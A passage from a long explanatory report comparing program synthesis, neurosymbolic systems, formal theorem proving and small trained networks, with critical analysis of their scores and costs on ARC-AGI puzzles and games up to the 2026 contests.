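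Each position in the program holds a set of probabilities over the possible tokens, so the whole calculation has a gradient. For a new task, the system keeps both networks fixed and adjusts the program by gradient steps until the program reproduces the examples. It gradually sharpens the probabilities so that each position puts nearly all its probability on one token.

In one test, Macfarlane and colleagues trained the system to shift sequences of 20 items by one to five places and then asked for shifts of six to ten. The first network's initial guess was never right, but gradient search raised accuracy to 99%. In another test, the system had to combine two operations that it had only seen separately. Search raised accuracy from 17% to 91%, while the best rival reached 29%. The learned programs show that the system handled unfamiliar shifts by combining familiar ones. One token had come to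 mean "shift by one place" and another "shift by two", and the system built a shift of eight from four of the first and two of the second. When the developers removed the separate tokens or the step-by-step execution, accuracy on the unfamiliar tasks fell to 5% or less.

These results are impressive, but the problems are very small. The system learns a new rule from a handful of examples only after very long training on related rules. Each network trained on 100,000 batches of 512 tasks, about 51 million tasks in all, to master operations such as shifting a list. Search also takes a lot of computation. Accuracy on the combination test kept rising as more computation was used, and the largest setting used 4,096 starting programs and 400 gradient steps, or 1.6 million program updates.

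The system learned from inputs and outputs alone, but on the harder DeepCoder problems it was competitive with ExeDec, a synthesiser that is also trained on the correct programs. An earlier network that stores the whole program as one block of numbers did better than the new system when a problem required familiar operations in a new order. The new system changes the representation but still uses backpropagation to train every part.

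### Language models that write and revise programs

A language model can guide a search for programs in an ordinary programming language such as Python. The model writes several programs based on the examples, and a computer runs them. The model then receives the wrong outputs and revises the most promising attempts. Jeremy Berman used this loop in *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, generating up to 500 Python functions per puzzle and selecting among them with an evolutionary method.

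Making many attempts is useful because running the programs exposes nearly all the bad ones and takes almost no compute. If one attempt in 200 is right, 500 independent attempts have a 92% chance of including a right one. If only one in 2,000 is right, the chance is 22%. Revision can improve the odds, but a model that never comes near the right idea gains little from revision or more attempts.

Two later systems use parts of DreamCoder's approach. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, whose work won second prize for papers in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), trained a language model on the records of its own program searches. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests, the system solved up to 52% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI without a hand-made DSL. The software documentation site Context7 describes a solver that starts with an empty library, saves promising Python programs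 and shows the relevant ones to the model on later puzzles. This solver scored 26.0% on the second version and 77.1% on the first, where it cost $2.56 per task, against $29 to $400 for comparable systems. Reusing old solutions seems to save a good deal of money, as it did for DreamCoder, although the systems differ in other ways and the comparison doesn't isolate the library's effect.

### Ndea and symbolic descent

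François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI, and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea to take program synthesis much further. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains Chollet's motive. It argues that a language model's success on a problem depends on how familiar the problem is, and not at all on how complex it is. The book illustrates this with a simple puzzle that no leading model could solve when Chollet wrote the chapter. The strong form of this claim no longer holds, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the second version of ARC-AGI in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Chollet can still argue that the models needed far too much data and computation to reach such scores.

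Ndea's proposed remedy is "symbolic descent". Envisioning's *Symbolic Descent*, a technology glossary entry, defines it as a search for the simplest symbolic program that explains the data, in place of gradient descent on weights. Envisioning's *Ghost Writer in the Machine (135)*, a newsletter about a 2026 talk by Chollet, describes the plan as a new branch of machine learning, distinct from both code generation and agents.

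The published descriptions of symbolic descent don't explain how it would do what its name implies. Gradient descent works because one backward pass shows how to improve every weight. A symbolic method needs some other signal that a half-finished program is close to a good one, and the hard part is finding that signal with little computation. Ndea does not appear to have published a working symbolic-descent system, a benchmark score for one or an estimate of the computation it would need. One of its researchers, Clément Bonnet, co-authored the Neural Language Interpreter paper, but that system depends on gradient descent in both training and search. For now symbolic descent is a research aim, and there is no efficiency claim to test.

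### AlexNot: a search without neural networks

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports figures for AlexNot, which was built to find out how far a system can get on ARC-AGI without a neural network. For each puzzle, an evolutionary search varies a population of candidate programs and favours those that compress the examples best. Hand-written pattern matchers guide the search by suggesting which operations might apply. AlexNot keeps many hypotheses and weighs them, so it produces an approximate probability distribution over answers. A person can read every step of its reasoning.

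It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of the second version of ARC-AGI, using 30 seconds of processor time per task. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 per task. They call the score comparable to those of the top three entries in the 2025 contest and the cost more than 5,000 times lower. The contest figure is $0.20 per task, about 5,700 times as much.

The claim of equal performance only partly holds. The top three scored 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64% on private puzzles, which their developers could not inspect, while AlexNot solved 16 of 120 public ones. With so few puzzles, the 95% confidence interval for AlexNot's score is about 8% to 21%, which includes the second- and third-place scores but not the winner's.

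The cost ratio is also less reliable than it looks. ARC Prize lists the same $0.20 for all five prize-winning scores of 2025, which suggests a shared computing allowance more than a measurement of each system. AlexNot's figure implies a price of about $0.004 per processor core per hour. At $0.04, which is closer to what cloud companies usually charge, the ratio would be about 600.

AlexNot's cost advantage shrinks further against a cheaper neural system. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small Transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model also scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. If the ARC-AGI-2 run cost the same 67 cents, it came to about half a cent per puzzle, or 160 times AlexNot's stated cost, for roughly half its score. AlexNot is still clearly cheaper and scores higher, but the size of its cost advantage depends heavily on which system it is compared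 with and on the price of a processor.

It is also unclear whether AlexNot could turn its savings into a higher score. Spending the contest's $0.20 per puzzle would allow it 5,700 times as much search. In the earlier example with 100 primitives, that allows fewer than two extra steps without a guide, and about five with a guide that keeps five options. The efficiency claim would be much stronger if a longer search raised AlexNot's score to the level of the better systems.

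#### What the hand-built knowledge contributes

AlexNot's pattern matchers encode what psychologists call core knowledge, such as movement, counting and sameness. The puzzles' designers restricted the hidden rules to the same concepts, so a developer knows in advance roughly which ideas a solver will need, though not how a new puzzle will combine them. The 30 seconds do not include the time people spent building this knowledge into the system.

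Core knowledge alone doesn't guarantee success, since the guided search that scored 3.5% also had a language made for these puzzles. Case and Danger evidently made better design choices, and the cost of that design work should be counted. Suppose for illustration that it took 500 hours at $50 an hour. That $25,000 would add $69 to the cost of each of the 360 public and private evaluation puzzles, and the design cost would fall to $0.20 per puzzle only with 125,000 puzzles. The neural entries' $0.20 presumably leaves out design and pretraining too, so including these costs would raise both figures, but the totals would no longer support a ratio in the thousands for a test of this size.

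#### The combined system and the current baseline

Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC's prize-winning score was 24.03%, but the leaderboard may have used different puzzles, so the gain from AlexNot is uncertain. If the gain is real, AlexNot's symbolic search solves some puzzles that NVARC misses, with almost no extra computation. This is probably AlexNot's most useful result. The combined system still needs a lot of computation, nearly all of it for NVARC.

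The 2025 entries are also an outdated baseline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the new winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles, and that a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than AlexNot and NVARC together. AlexNot may still be the cheapest way to solve 13% of these puzzles, but its result is not evidence of what solving 90% would cost. Case and Danger present AlexNot as a proof of concept and do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

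### Can program search leave its small languages?

Macfarlane and colleagues give the standard objections to DSLs, which are that people have to build them by hand, they may not transfer to other domains, and searching them takes a great deal of computation. AlexNot illustrates the first two points. Case and Danger made a separate version, AlexNot-ODE, which recovered differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements in physics, the life sciences and business. The general method carried over, but people can list the likely building blocks of both puzzles and equations. Nobody has a comparable list for recognising a cup in a photograph or following a conversation.

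A learned language doesn't have to be built by hand. The Neural Language Interpreter discovered "shift by one" without anyone specifying it, but its current language is weaker than most DSLs. A token can't take a number as an argument, so "add k" needs a different token or sequence for each k, and programs have no conditional branches. Macfarlane and colleagues expect longer programs to require search that uses less compute, and perhaps changes to the architecture. Their experiments show that a network can discover reusable instructions in a narrow domain, but not whether it could do so for the variety of material that language models handle.

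Program synthesis has already achieved much more with general-purpose code. Python can express any computation, so developers don't need a new language for each domain, and a language model has already learned which programs people tend to write. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the third version of ARC-AGI, a set of small games with no stated rules or goals. In its software, Schema, a language model writes a game's rules as a program, compares the program's predictions with what has happened so far, revises the program, and uses it to plan the next moves.

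OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with Schema, with no change to its weights. The procedure retried any game that scored below 80, with the model's reasoning set to maximum, and kept the better result, but retries are unlikely to account for most of the 82-point gap. An explicit program that the system can run and correct seems to be a very good way to represent an unfamiliar game. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which evolves code, applies the same principle outside games, as do language models that write proofs for a proof checker.

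Answering the objection by searching over Python programs means giving up the efficiency claim that made program synthesis attractive. Python has far more possible programs than any DSL, so the search is feasible only with a pretrained model to guide it. The work of determining which programs are plausible has moved from designing a DSL to pretraining a model.

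## Neurosymbolic systems: networks joined to explicit rules

A neurosymbolic system divides work between neural networks and explicit symbols, such as logical rules, plans or program code, which a computer executes exactly as written. In pure program synthesis, the program does the whole task once the search has found it, whereas a neurosymbolic system keeps a network for the parts that nobody can write rules for, such as recognising a handwritten digit or guessing which proof step to try next. Its advocates expect it to be more efficient because the network doesn't have to learn what the rules already state.

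### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest neurosymbolic systems use a neural network for perception and explicit rules for reasoning. In a robot that moves blocks, for example, a vision network locates each block and a rule-based planner selects which one to move. If the network mistakes one block for another, the planner can select the wrong block even when its logic is flawless.

A network can also propose answers for a symbolic checker to verify, as when a language model guides a search for programs. This works for proofs and for code with good tests, but not for questions whose answers no program can check.

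The third arrangement trains the network through the logic. Ordinary logic, like an ordinary program, gives no useful gradient, but replacing true and false with probabilities lets backpropagation carry the error from a wrong conclusion through the rule and into the network.

The label "neurosymbolic" is broad. Chaudhuri also applies it to language-model agents that run the code they write and learn from the result. By that definition the leading AI products of 2026 are already neurosymbolic, so the success of a neurosymbolic system doesn't show that a rival to large-scale deep learning is succeeding.

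### Learning digits from their sums

A small example shows how a rule can reduce the training data a network needs. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, trained a network on pairs of handwritten digits. They labelled each pair only with its sum, not with the individual digits, so a picture of a 3 and a picture of a 5 came with the label 8.

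The network gives each picture ten probabilities, one per digit. A hand-written rule states that the label is the sum of the two digits. The probability of the label 8 is therefore

P(8) = Σ p(first is i) · p(second is 8 − i), for i from 0 to 8.

Suppose a half-trained network gives the first picture a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being an 8, and the second a 70% chance of being a 5 and a 30% chance of being a 0. Two combinations add up to 8. The pair 3 and 5 has probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the pair 8 and 0 has probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so P(8) = 0.54. The correct pair, 3 and 5, accounts for 0.42/0.54, or 78%, of that total. Training on −log P(8) then pushes the network exactly as if a person had labelled the first picture "3" and the second "5", each with 78% confidence.

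A single sum can fit several pairs of digits, but many sums together determine which digit each picture shows. A pair of pictures of the same digit d always has the label 2d, so only the correct name for each digit fits all the labels.

The rule reduces the number of labels needed because the network has less to learn. Without the rule, the network has to learn the sum for each of the 100 combinations of two digits, and 300 labelled pairs provide about three examples of each. With the rule, it only has to recognise ten digits, and the same 300 pairs contain about 60 pictures of each.

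| Task | Labelled pairs | Network alone | Network with rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit sums | 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| One-digit sums | 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| One-digit sums | 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 15,000 | 60.9% | 95.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 1,500 | 1.3% | 87.2% |
| Two-digit sums | 150 | 0.8% | 72.7% |

For one-digit sums, the rule gives nearly the same accuracy with a tenth of the labels. The digit network from the one-digit task also scored 93.4% on two-digit sums without further training. But the comparison favors the rule, because the system without it had to learn addition from pictures.

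A network can also learn to satisfy a rule while misreading its inputs. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced the written sum with a third picture, the network learned to call every digit 0, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. They had to add a training term that rewarded the use of all ten digits. In another experiment, on pictures of coins, more than half the runs failed until the researchers labelled a few of the coins directly. Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) call this lack of labels for the intermediate symbols a significant challenge. They describe using a pretrained foundation model to supply the symbols, which avoids the new training but depends on the foundation model's earlier training.

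The logic takes computation too. In a simplified poker task, preparing the logical calculation took 1.3 seconds per example, while running the network and the finished calculation took 0.05 seconds. Storing calculations for reuse helps, but the number of possible explanations can grow quickly. For example, up to a million pairs of six-digit numbers can have the same sum.

### A robot that plans with rules

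The most direct energy comparison comes from Tufts University. In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot arm play Towers of Hanoi with blocks. The arm had to move a tower from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

One competitor was π0, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence. It is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games. The neurosymbolic system learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking blocks and never saw a complete game. People labelled the transitions between states in these demonstrations, and a logic solver used the labelled transitions to infer what each action requires and changes. A standard planner then used these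 rules to find a sequence of moves, while small networks located the blocks and controlled the arm.

| Measure | Fine-tuned π0 | Neurosymbolic system |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks, absent from training | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 hours 26 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 megajoules | 0.85 megajoules |
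| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kilojoules | 0.83 kilojoules |

The neurosymbolic system used about 80 times less energy than π0 in training and about 27 times less in operation per successful three-block game. The training figure for π0 covers only fine-tuning. Including its pretraining would widen the training gap, and including the human labelling would narrow it.

It is less clear that the symbols produced the saving. Duggan and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that received a perfect plan, one instruction at a time, and it didn't finish any games. A three-block game takes seven moves. If each move succeeds independently, a system that is 99% reliable on single moves should finish 93% of games, and one that is 87% reliable should finish 38%. These predictions are close to the actual 95% and 34%, so most of the three-block gap could come from how reliably each system moved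 one block. The neurosymbolic system's control networks received only the positions of the relevant objects, which probably made control much easier. Its symbolic structure determined which objects were relevant, but an engineer could also give a purely neural controller only those positions.

The four-block result is better evidence for planning with rules, because the planner found a 15-move solution that no demonstration contained. But the evidence comes from one simulated puzzle with a few strict rules, and from a comparison with one system from 2024. The title of Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* is much broader than this evidence supports.

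Other researchers are adding symbolic plans to large models instead of replacing the models. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), open models with 4 to 27 billion weights used a symbolic planner that ruled out impossible actions. They outperformed larger models that chose actions directly, and generated fewer tokens. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a vision-language-action model that follows a symbolic plan one step at a time. Both systems still depend on large-scale deep learning.

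### Writing the robot's rules in advance

A language model can write the symbolic part. CaP-Agent0, an earlier robot agent, writes code, observes what the robot does and corrects the code, which can take 66 language-model calls per attempt. *RHO* (Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) moves this work to before deployment. A coding agent edits a whole repository of programs, tests them in a simulator, reads the errors and revises the code. The search extends GEPA, an evolutionary method, and continues from repositories that do best on at least one test case. The repository with the highest average score becomes the robot's policy. It still calls pretrained networks to see and grasp, but on the two benchmarks described here, no language model writes or corrects code while the robot works.

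On seven simulated tasks, RHO succeeded in 490 of 700 attempts and CaP-Agent0 in 478. The difference is too small to show that RHO is better, but RHO achieved about the same result without CaP-Agent0's repeated calls. When CaP-Agent0 also had to rely on a single program per attempt, its success rate fell from 68% to 24%. Results varied widely between tasks. RHO passed an object between two arms in 86% of attempts, compared with 20% for CaP-Agent0, but restacked cubes in only 54%, compared with CaP-Agent0's 89%.

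RHO's search cost $2,821. If CaP-Agent0's calls cost, for example, 50 cents per attempt, RHO would become cheaper after about 5,600 attempts. A factory robot would soon make that many attempts, but a household robot that meets a new task every day might not.

The code also worked better when the tasks changed. On LIBERO-PRO, a test that moves objects or alters the instructions, RHO succeeded in 45% of attempts, against 12.8% for π0.5, a successor to π0, even though RHO had searched only on the unaltered tasks. All of these tests took place in simulation, and 45% is still too low for most practical uses.

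Requiring a more rigid symbolic format lowered performance. The open model Qwen3.6-27B scored 35% when it could organise its policy code freely, but 18% when Elmaaroufi and colleagues required it to write the policy as a finite-state machine, a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them. The benefit seems to come from reusable code, and RHO needs a strong pretrained model to write it.

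### Formal proof

Mathematical proof is the strongest case for the propose-and-check arrangement, because a program can verify every step. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry. Its symbolic engine derives every fact it can from a diagram. If the desired conclusion isn't among them, a language model adds a point, such as the midpoint of a side, and the engine tries again. The model learned from 100 million theorems and proofs that the engine had generated.

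The engine alone solved 14 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved 18 with hand-written rules for adding points and 25 with the language model. GPT-4 solved none by itself. Adding the language model to the engine seems to have made the decisive difference.

A later experiment casts doubt on that. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a symbolic engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and added points at random. It solved 25 of the same problems with no neural network and only ordinary processors, and 28 when it favoured promising points, such as those where three or more lines meet. Duan and colleagues also found an error in one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs. In this narrow field, a fast symbolic engine can match AlphaGeometry's results without a neural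 network.

The engine can work only on problems that its language can express. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, extended the language to cover 88% of the olympiad geometry problems from a 25-year period, up from 66%. With a better engine and better synthetic data as well, the share of problems solved rose from 54% to 84%.

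Lean, a general language for computer-checked proofs, covers far more of mathematics than a geometry engine does. It leaves more of the work to the network, because it reliably rejects bad steps but doesn't derive long chains of good ones as a geometry engine does. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, another DeepMind system, in which a network with 3 billion weights proposes steps and Lean checks them. A language model translated about a million problems into 80 million formal versions, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove or disprove them. At the 2024 olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry.

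The gain here came mainly from training the network. Lean's rules stayed the same throughout, but the final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with a search budget of 300 simulations. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. Training took about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to running 4,000 specialised chips for 20 days. It also depended on Lean, which could check proofs so that correct ones were rewarded even when no human solution was available.

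Progress since then has followed the same pattern. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, and that two other systems solved all 12. One of those two was the open, general-purpose agent that *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes. All three systems rely on the same checker, so the differences between them must come from the models and how they search. General models of 2026 can also work out a proof in ordinary mathematical language and then translate it into Lean, in which case Lean certifies the proof but plays no part in finding it.

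Work on formal proof is therefore strong evidence that symbols make a network's output trustworthy, but weak evidence that they reduce the computation needed to build a capable system. Only the geometry results show a large saving.

### Symbols that networks form by themselves

If networks develop symbols during training, engineers may not need to add any. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give substantial evidence that they do. A network represents a sentence as long lists of numbers, called vectors. Simply adding a vector for each word would make "cats chase dogs" identical to "dogs chase cats". A tensor product representation avoids this by combining each word's vector f with a vector r for its role, such as subject or object:

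E = W · Σ (fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W stretches the result and b shifts it to fit the network's own vectors.

The researchers chose a set of roles, fitted this formula to a network's internal vectors, and replaced those vectors with the formula's output. If the network still answered correctly, the formula had captured the information needed to answer. The researchers found this structure in seven language models and studied one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The substitution reduced its average accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

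They could also edit the symbols. If the model is given −2 + 3 × −4, replacing its internal 3 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 98% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, including moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject, the average success rate was 90%. The formula usually worked even for combinations of word and role left out when it was fitted, so the model can't simply have stored each combination separately. The tasks used narrow templates, and the study doesn't show how the model computes with the structure it stores. Still, it seriously weakens the claim that networks have no symbols.

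Advocates of explicit symbols can reply that the symbols hidden in neural networks are only approximate, as McCoy and colleagues conclude. In one test, a second network correctly reconstructed complex sentences from GPT-OSS's internal vectors 71% of the time, compared with 96% when it used the formula's cleaner version of them. The models also needed far more language than a child hears to form these symbols, so built-in structure might still reduce the data needed.

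Symbols must be exact to offer guarantees. Chaudhuri describes controllers in which a short program decides when a network may act. Researchers verify such a controller by assuming that the network could do anything and proving that the whole controller remains safe. This proof would be impossible if the deciding rule existed only as a tendency in the network's weights. But the guarantee covers only what the symbols describe. The Tufts planner followed its rules exactly, yet the robot failed 22% of its four-block games. Similarly, Lean can certify a correct proof of a mistranslated problem.

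Using hidden symbols also takes a lot of computation. Llama-3.1-8b, one of the seven models, needs about 16 billion operations to produce a single token, while a processor can add two numbers in one operation. But a large model can avoid most of this computation by writing a program once and running it many times, as RHO does. Both the developers of large models and their rivals can therefore use explicit rules to save computation.

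## What the ARC-AGI puzzles show when the methods are compared

Researchers have tested program searches, small networks and the largest commercial models on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which makes the puzzles the closest thing AI research has to a common test of rival methods. ARC Prize also publishes what many of the systems cost to run, so the methods can be compared on cost as well as score.

### Chollet's measure of intelligence

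François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 along with a definition of intelligence. A developer can buy skill at almost any single task with enough built-in knowledge or practice, so Chollet argued that skill alone proves little. What matters is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over many tasks, of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience).

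Prior knowledge is what the system has at the start, and experience is what it sees while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond that experience. The formula leaves out computation, money and energy, so a system could be highly intelligent by this measure and still be very expensive. ARC Prize adds cost as a separate requirement. Its *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, and gives contest entries a computing budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

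*Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) shows an easy puzzle from the first version of ARC-AGI. The input is a grid with a few coloured cells. In the output, every red cell has gained four yellow cells at its corners, every blue cell has gained four orange cells along its sides, and cyan and magenta cells are unchanged. Most people see the rule at once. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this one helps little, although all the rules draw on the same core knowledge.

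### From puzzles to games

The third version of ARC-AGI, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games, one of which is a maze with guards and moving patrols. According to Zeng and colleagues, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and a list of legal actions, but no rules, goal or list of objects. The player has to try actions to learn what they do, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win.

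ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games first. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system earns full marks for a level if it uses no more actions than the baseline, and fewer marks if it uses more. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that beating the baseline earns no bonus, that later levels carry more weight, and that ARC Prize planned to stop a system at five times the human number of actions.

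This scoring penalizes heavy use of experience. Each action gives the player one more observation, so a system that tries everything scores badly even if it eventually wins. A score of 100% is well above typical human play, because people who fail a level get nothing for it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The best commercial model at launch scored 0.51% on the hidden games.

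### Small networks trained on the puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Sapient Intelligence released in 2025, seemed to show that a brain-inspired design could rival large language models on the puzzles. It scored about 40% on the first version of ARC-AGI. HRM has 27 million weights in two linked modules, a slow one for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed calculation, modeled on the different speeds at which regions of the brain work.

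ARC Prize then tested which parts of HRM's design mattered, in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (August 2025). Replacing the two-speed hierarchy with an ordinary Transformer of similar size made little difference. Much of the gain came from an outer loop, in which the network takes its latest answer as input and improves it over several rounds, with a training signal at each round. That loop has no particular connection to the brain, so HRM's score is weak evidence for brain-inspired architecture.

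The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, keeps the loop and drops the hierarchy. One small network holds a puzzle x, a current answer y and a set of working notes z, all as lists of numbers. It repeats two operations for up to 16 rounds:

1. Update the notes several times, using the puzzle, the answer and the notes: z ← f(x, y, z).
2. Update the answer once, using the answer and the notes: y ← f(y, z).

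According to ARC Prize (2025), TRM scored 45% on the first version and 8% on the second with only 7 million weights.

Like the Universal Transformer, the Tiny Recursive Model has few weights but uses a lot of computation, because the same network runs many times for each answer. Training was also long. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, McGovern (2025) puts it at about 750,000 steps of 768 examples each, or 576 million examples in total. Most must be repeats or altered copies, since few ARC puzzles are public. A contest entry has time for only about 15,000 steps of 384 examples each, a hundredth of that total, so McGovern considers training on public puzzles beforehand and fine-tuning during the contest.

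Vakde's small Transformer, which cost 67 cents to train, also casts doubt on the value of the loop. It has no recursion, yet it scored 44% on the public puzzles of the first version, about the same as TRM. Vakde objects to the figure of 7 million weights for TRM, because it leaves out a large table of learned vectors that identify the puzzles. Vakde's earlier *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* estimates that TRM trains more than 300 million weights in all. The same post describes a $2 training run as 333 times cheaper than TRM's, which implies that TRM cost roughly $670 to train, about a thousand times as much as the later 67-cent model.

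Vakde's method turns each pair of grids into a sequence of tokens and trains a Transformer to predict the output grid. Each puzzle has its own learned vector, which the network adds to every token from that puzzle, so the vector comes to represent the puzzle's rule. Each token's position has three coordinates, two for its place in the grid and one for which grid it belongs to, so matching cells in the input and output line up. Removing either the puzzle vector or the three-coordinate positions cut the score from 44% to 24%. To answer, the model solves rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzle, reverses those changes and submits the two most common grids.

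The model trains on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles as well as on the training puzzles, with the test answers hidden. This is legitimate, since every solver may study the examples, but it means the system learns all the evaluation puzzles together. When Vakde trained a separate model on each puzzle, the score fell to 20%.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is designed to work under that stricter condition. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights, trains on that puzzle alone and gives one answer. It has only 76,000 weights and searches for the network that describes the puzzle in the fewest bits, much as a program synthesiser searches for the shortest program.

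| System | What it trains on | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRM | public puzzles and many altered copies | 45% | 8% | about $670 of training, by Vakde's estimate |
| Vakde's Transformer | training puzzles plus the examples in the evaluation puzzles | 44% | 7% | 67 cents in all |
| CompressARC | only the puzzle it is solving | 20% | about 4% | 20 minutes per puzzle on one graphics card |

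CompressARC is probably the purest demonstration of sample efficiency in the series, because it learns only from a handful of grids. But it isn't especially fast. At 20 minutes each, 400 puzzles take 133 hours, while Vakde's model needs an hour and a half on a faster card.

Test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights using the examples in the puzzles it has to solve, accounts for much of these networks' performance. N8python reports in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* that a plain Transformer with 50 million weights solved 9% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it answered directly, and 47.75% with test-time training and voting across 128 altered copies of each puzzle.

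None of these systems has general ability. They can't read a sentence or play one of the ARC-AGI-3 games, and they need at least some further training to solve a puzzle that arrives after training. Their ability is limited even on puzzles, since TRM and Vakde's model both scored less than a fifth as much on the second version of the test as on the first. Vakde chose the test partly because every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. Still, the results show that a network can learn a narrow family of rules from about a thousand puzzles, for less than a dollar and without any text from the internet. The systems differ from current deep learning only in scale, because they are all trained by backpropagation.

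### The contests of 2025 and 2026

NVARC won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03% on the second version of the puzzles. It combined a pretrained network, artificial practice puzzles, test-time training and components based on TRM. ARC Prize concluded at the time that better engineering could close the remaining accuracy gap, but that closing the efficiency gap still required new scientific ideas.

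In the next year's results, published on December 4, 2026, four teams scored above 85% within the contest's computing limits. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. The teams had to make their systems open source and able to run offline, so none could call a commercial model during the test. The network with 76 million weights scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, more than four times what TRM and Vakde's model scored on the second version, although the evaluation puzzles differ.

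These scores are the best evidence in the series that the puzzles can be solved with little computation. They are much weaker evidence about how much computation it takes to build a solver. As McGovern points out, the contest limits computation only during the test, so entrants may pretrain for as long as they like. In the cost formula, ARC Prize caps v but not F. Even a network trained from scratch can acquire knowledge from a larger network that generated its practice puzzles.

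Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) shows in more detail what such systems contain, describing the top three entries in the parallel ARC-AGI-3 contest at the end of June. The leading entry, from the company Tufa Labs, was a Qwen model with 27 billion weights that wrote and ran Python to examine the board, test ideas and choose actions. The other two showed pictures of the board to Gemma-4-31B, a pretrained Google model, and had it name the next moves.

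All three therefore began with a large pretrained network, and their developers got little from hand-made additions. Tufa found that specialised tools made its model play worse, and credited its gains to better base models and the use of images. The third-placed developer built software for comparing candidate moves, but the best run used none of it. Tufa won the ARC-AGI-3 contest in December with 72.56%. Small specialised systems have done well on the puzzles, but the leading systems on the games that summer were conventional language models with some added software.

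### General models and the software around them

The scores of commercial models on the games depend heavily on how much of their earlier reasoning and moves the test software keeps. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on the hidden games. ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

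OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of losing it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but the change seems fair because any customer can use the same settings and nobody designed them for these games. The Decoder reports that Chollet accepts such settings if testers state them and their cost.

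ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups. In the standard setup, every model gets the same plain interface and keeps only the notes it chooses to write. In the provider's setup, the model also keeps its reasoning and can summarise a long record. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below come from ARC Prize and Faisal. Each ARC-AGI-2 score for OpenAI is the best in that model family.

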